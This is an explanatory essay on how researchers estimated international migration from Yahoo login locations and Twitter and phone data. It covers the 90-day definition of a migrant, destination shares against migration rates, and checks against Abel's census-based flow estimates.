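Klein and Weber (2025) have since commented on the Facebook study in *The COVID-19 pandemic had heterogeneous effects on migration dynamics*. They praise the data and don't object to the weighting, but they dispute the explanation for the 64% fall in migration in 2020, which Chi and colleagues attribute partly to border controls. In earlier work with Zagheni, they had found that travel bans were associated with a rise in the number of migrants from the affected countries, apparently because the bans stranded people who would otherwise have gone home. A correct total can therefore hide opposite effects on arrivals and departures.

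All the official figures in these tests are for arrivals, mostly in fairly rich countries. They include people who came from poor countries, which makes the tests more demanding than the one available to Zagheni and Weber in 2012. But there are few reliable figures for migration from one poor country to another, and someone who moves overland to a neighbouring country may be much less likely to use Facebook than someone who flies to New Zealand.

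## Mapping moves between countries from Yahoo logins

The email study estimated how often people of each age and sex moved abroad. In *Studying inter-national mobility through IP geolocation* (2013), State, Weber and Zagheni used a year of Yahoo logins to find out where people moved.

### From logins to spells

The researchers first joined each user's logins into spells, which are stretches of time in which all the logins came from one country. Suppose a man logs in regularly from Spain from 1 July to 3 December, and then from Morocco from 9 December to 30 June. He has a spell of 155 days in Spain and one of 204 days in Morocco, and where he was during the six days between is unknown.

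Faulty locations can create false spells, so the researchers set a limit of 150 km/h on how fast a user could plausibly travel. A user who logs in from Berlin and appears to log in from New York an hour later would have to travel at about 6,400 km/h. She more likely connected through her employer's network or a virtual private network.

The limit is well below the speed of an airliner. If it applied to every pair of consecutive logins, it would also catch a passenger who logged in before leaving London and again in New York ten hours later, because her logins would have to be at least 37 hours apart to pass. Many travellers would have passed, since the average user logged in only about twice a week, but the limit could still have excluded some real long-distance moves by frequent users.

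The researchers also required a user's spells to cover at least 300 days of the year. This excluded people who logged in too rarely to track, as well as anyone who opened an account in November or stopped using Yahoo when they moved to a new country. They also removed users with spells of less than a day. These often come from location errors, though someone who lives in France and works in Geneva could produce them every weekday.

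### Who counted as a migrant

The study defines a migrant as a user who spent at least 90 days in each of exactly two countries within the year. In the email study, a migrant is someone whose main country changed from one period to the next. A tourist is someone who spent less than a month in another country, so a person who spent two months abroad is neither a migrant nor a tourist.

The researchers treated the country of residence that a user had stated in their Yahoo account as the origin and the other country as the destination, because two long stays alone do not show which way the user moved. If the man in the example had stated Spain, he would count as a migrant from Spain to Morocco.

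The direction of a move can't be determined if the account's owner stated no country, or stated one that matches neither of the countries they logged in from. State and colleagues excluded 6%, 17% and 2% of the migrants they had found, roughly a quarter in all, leaving 223,344.

The stated country can also give the wrong direction for a move. A woman might have opened her account in Ecuador, moved to Spain in 2005 and returned to Ecuador in January 2012. Because her account still lists Ecuador, she would count as a migrant from Ecuador to Spain in 2012, although she moved from Spain to Ecuador that year. The order of her stays in the two countries would have given the right direction, but for people who go back and forth several times a year, that order depends on when the records happen to begin.

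### Shares of migrants instead of migration rates

The study's main result is a set of conditional probabilities of migration. For each country of origin, this is the share of its observed migrants who went to a given destination:

*p*(*j* | *i*) = *M*ᵢⱼ / *M*ᵢ

Here *M*ᵢⱼ is the number of migrants from country *i* to country *j*, and *M*ᵢ is the number from country *i* to all destinations. The calculation excludes people who did not migrate, so the result is not a migration rate. The following figures are invented.

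| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Migrants | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Migrants to the United States | 600 | 600 |
| Share of migrants who went to the United States | 60% | 30% |
| Moves to the United States per 1,000 users | 0.6 | 6 |

A migrant from Country A is twice as likely as one from Country B to have chosen the United States, but a user in Country B is ten times as likely to move there because emigration from Country B is so much more common. The login study provides the shares of migrants who chose the United States (60% and 30%), but not the rates at which users move there (0.6 and 6). It also has no age and sex profile, so it cannot be used to confirm or correct the curves from the email study.

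Using shares removes one kind of bias. If Yahoo users emigrate twice as often as other people but choose the same destinations, the count for every destination doubles and the shares stay the same. The shares are wrong if Yahoo users choose different destinations. Suppose 700 of a country's emigrants go to a neighbouring country and 300 to the United States, and the data include 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The researchers would see 14 migrants to the neighbour and 30 to the United States, so the American share would appear to be 68% instead of 30%.

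This concern is realistic for poor countries, where a flight and a visa cost far more than a bus ticket across the border. It could also arise at the destination, because someone who moves to a country where few people use Yahoo may stop logging in and fall short of the 300 days.

### Where the migrants went

The data included at least 50 migrants from each of 132 countries. The United States was the top destination for migrants from 58 of these countries, France for 20 and Britain for 10. The ranking is uncertain for the smallest groups. If 10 of a country's 50 observed migrants went to one destination, that destination's share is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

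Besides the routes to the United States, the maps showed that France, Spain and England had strong links with their former colonies, though Portugal did not. State and colleagues also saw India, China, Australia, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa emerging as regional destinations for both migrants and tourists.

They then fitted a regression to 4,641 country pairs to see which characteristics were associated with migration. A colonial tie multiplied the odds of migrating to a country by 3.93, with the other characteristics held constant. Odds are the share who go divided by the share who don't, so a destination that would otherwise attract 2% of a country's migrants would attract about 7% with a colonial tie, and one that would otherwise attract 20% would attract about half.

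A common language also raised the odds of migration, and those of tourism even more. Distance and visa requirements lowered the odds. The visa result does not show how many more people would come if a government dropped the requirement. Governments tend to require visas from nationalities they expect to arrive in large numbers, which could hide part of the deterrent effect. Countries with friendly relations may both waive visas and exchange many migrants for other reasons, which could make the effect look larger than it is.

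The regression's prediction error was 0.290, about 22% lower than a baseline's 0.370. The characteristics therefore help predict where migrants go, but leave much unexplained. The United States was the largest surprise, attracting far more migrants than the model predicted from its distance, visa rules and few colonial ties.

The logins also showed how often migrants travelled back and forth between origin and destination from their first move to the end of the year, a measure called pendularity. Migrants within Europe averaged 2.52 trips a year, compared with 1.80 for those within the Americas. Pendularity was generally higher between nearby countries, but it remained high in the European Economic Area, where citizens can live and work in one another's countries, after the researchers accounted for distance and visas.

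These averages probably understate the true number of trips. A weekend trip home is recorded only if the traveller logs in, and removing users with very short spells would have excluded many people who cross a border daily. Both omissions may affect Europe more than the Americas, since short visits are easier where countries are small and close together.

### What ninety days includes and misses

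A Moroccan who picks fruit in Spain for four months and a student on a one-semester exchange both count as migrants under the 90-day rule, but not under the twelve-month threshold that the United Nations recommends. Including them may be an advantage for a study of mobility, since official statistics often leave such people out. However, the resulting map mixes people who have settled abroad with people who will soon go home.

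The rule also misses many people who settle permanently, because the records cover only one year. To be counted, someone who moves once and stays must spend at least 90 days of that year in each country. If the year starts on 1 July 2011, the move has to fall between about 29 September and 1 April, which is roughly half the year. If permanent moves were spread evenly over the year, the study would miss about half of them.

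The choice of starting month can also distort shares by favouring some destinations over others, because people don't move to every destination at the same times of year. Chi and colleagues found that migration from India to New Zealand peaks in February, when the academic year begins there. A student who arrived in New Zealand in February 2012 could meet the 90-day rule in both countries. One who left India for an American university in late August 2011 had spent less than 60 days of the study year in India, and would qualify only if she went home for long enough before the following July.

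There is no natural length of stay at which a visitor becomes a migrant. *The Residence History Inference Problem* criticises the login study, along with other research on digital traces, for inferring residence by rules of thumb. It offers an exact method that finds the sequence of homes for which a person spends the fewest days away from home. This makes the inference consistent, but the researcher still has to choose a minimum length for each period of residence, such as 90 days or twelve months, because otherwise every holiday would count as a change of home.

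Weber, Zagheni and Abel later worked with Fiorio and others to measure how much the choice of definition matters, in *Using twitter data to estimate the relationships between short-term mobility* (2017). They followed about 62,000 Twitter users in the United States between 2010 and 2016, and estimated migration within the country many times from the same tweets, changing the definition of migration each time.

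A 2017 poster by lead author Fiorio, *Using Twitter Data to Estimate the Relationships between Short-term and Long-term Migration*, explains the procedure. It places each tweet in one of nine regions and defines a user's home on a given date as the region where they tweeted most during a window around that date. The length of the window is called the duration. The calculation is repeated for a later date, and the time between the two dates is called the interval. A user whose home differs between the two dates counts as a migrant.

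Suppose a New Yorker spends two weeks in Florida at Christmas. She appears to have migrated to Florida if her home is determined from a one-week window around 28 December, but not if the window is twelve weeks. As expected, Fiorio found that longer durations lowered the migration rate at nearly all intervals. Longer intervals raised it at nearly all durations, since people had more time to move. The same tweets therefore produced many different migration rates, depending on how migration was defined.

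In a follow-up, *Analyzing the Effect of Time in Migration Measurement* (2021), Fiorio, Zagheni and colleagues compared windows of one, four and twelve weeks in three datasets. Among 146,352 mobile phone users in Senegal, who had used their phones on more than three quarters of days, four weeks was enough to remove the short-term peaks caused by travel. Data from Twitter and Gowalla, a short-lived app for sharing locations, were still somewhat unstable at twelve weeks. The researchers recommended at least four weeks for phone records like Senegal's and more than twelve for unprocessed social media data.

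The 90-day period is slightly longer than twelve weeks, and Yahoo users logged in more regularly than most Twitter users tweeted. The rule therefore probably excluded most holidays, though not a semester abroad or a season's work.

Chi and colleagues tried a similar threshold on Facebook data. They lowered the required stay in the destination from most of a year to three months out of six and found only slightly more migrants. The correlation with official European figures fell from 0.93 to 0.86. The change might have been larger with the Yahoo logins, because Facebook's model of where users live had already filtered out some short trips.

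The choice of duration may also affect measured migration rates much more than the list of leading destinations. Fiorio and colleagues compared moves from one month to the next with moves from one half-year to the next, for 72 routes between American regions and 182 between regions of Senegal. Routes with many short-term moves generally had many long-term moves as well. This pattern is less certain to hold between countries, because many let foreigners visit for up to 90 days without a visa but strictly limit longer stays.

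Even a sensible threshold can misclassify individuals. *Challenges when identifying migration from geo-located Twitter data* shows four users whom two algorithms had both classified as migrants, but human annotators confirmed only two of them. Four illustrative cases cannot give an error rate, but they show the value of context. One of the confirmed migrants, who had moved from Britain to Amsterdam while still travelling on business, mentioned a new home in a tweet, and the Yahoo researchers had no such messages.

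### Checking the map against older estimates

The researchers acknowledged that Yahoo users were not a representative sample. They did not correct for this, but argued that their results agreed with migration theory and census-based estimates.

Agreement with theory is fairly weak evidence here. Sociologists already knew that migrants tend to follow colonial ties and shared languages, so a dataset without these patterns would be suspect, but a biased sample could show them too. Educated people in a former French colony are more likely than their neighbours to speak French, to move to France and to use Yahoo. The test also gives little support to the study's newer findings, such as the emerging regional destinations, because they had no established pattern to match.

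For the comparison with census data, the researchers used estimates by the demographer Guy Abel. They listed each country's top five destinations in the logins and in Abel's figures for 1990 to 2000, and found an overlap of more than 40%. Five countries picked at random from 190 would overlap by less than 3% on average. Naming the same five popular destinations for every country would be a more demanding baseline, and might also produce a substantial overlap.

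Abel's figures are themselves estimates. Abel (2013), in *Estimating global migration flow tables using place of birth data*, inferred flows among 191 countries from World Bank tables that show where people born in each country were living at the start of each decade. In his worked example, of the people born in country B, 555 live in B at first, 55 in A and 50 in C. At the next count, the numbers are 505, 80 and 75. The smallest number of moves that explains the change is 50, with 25 people going from B to A and 25 from B to C.

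The method assumes that as many people as possible stayed where they were, so it estimates the minimum number of moves. Across the four countries in the example, it gives 150 migrants, compared with 881 from the same tables without the assumption. Abel and Cohen later tested six such methods against reported data in *Bilateral international migration flow estimates for 200 countries* (2019). Two newer methods performed consistently better than the 2013 version.

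The United States shows why the comparison is hard to interpret. In the logins, the top five destinations for migrants from the United States were Mexico, China, India, Canada and the Philippines. If this list differs from Abel's list for the 1990s, it may be because more people moved from the United States to China and India as those countries' economies grew quickly after 2000. Or Yahoo may have had unusually many users among Chinese and Indian professionals in America. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing the lists, because they differ in both period and sample.

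The methods could also produce different lists from the same moves. Suppose 100,000 Indians move to the United States during a decade and 30,000 others return to India. Leaving deaths aside, the number of Indian-born residents in the United States rises by 70,000. Abel's method would yield 70,000 moves to the United States and none back, whereas the logins could record the returns. The logins could also make long visits look like migration. An Indian engineer who opened her account in California and spent four months of the year with her parents in Delhi would count as a migrant from the United States to India.

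Agreement between the lists would not rule out bias either, since a real change and a bias could cancel out. The comparison is also least informative where the Yahoo data are scarcest. In his summary for the World Bank, McKenzie considered selection a more serious problem for moves between developing countries and pointed to the very small number of users in Africa.

A comparison for the same year would be more useful and is now possible. *Deep learning four decades of human migration* (Gaskin and Abel, 2026) estimates annual flows among 230 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023, using neural networks trained on migrant stocks, Facebook data and the available official flows, which are mostly European. Comparing its figures for 2011 and 2012 with the logins would remove the gap of more than ten years. However, its estimates follow the twelve-month definition, so they would still leave out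 many of the students and seasonal workers whom the 90-day rule includes.
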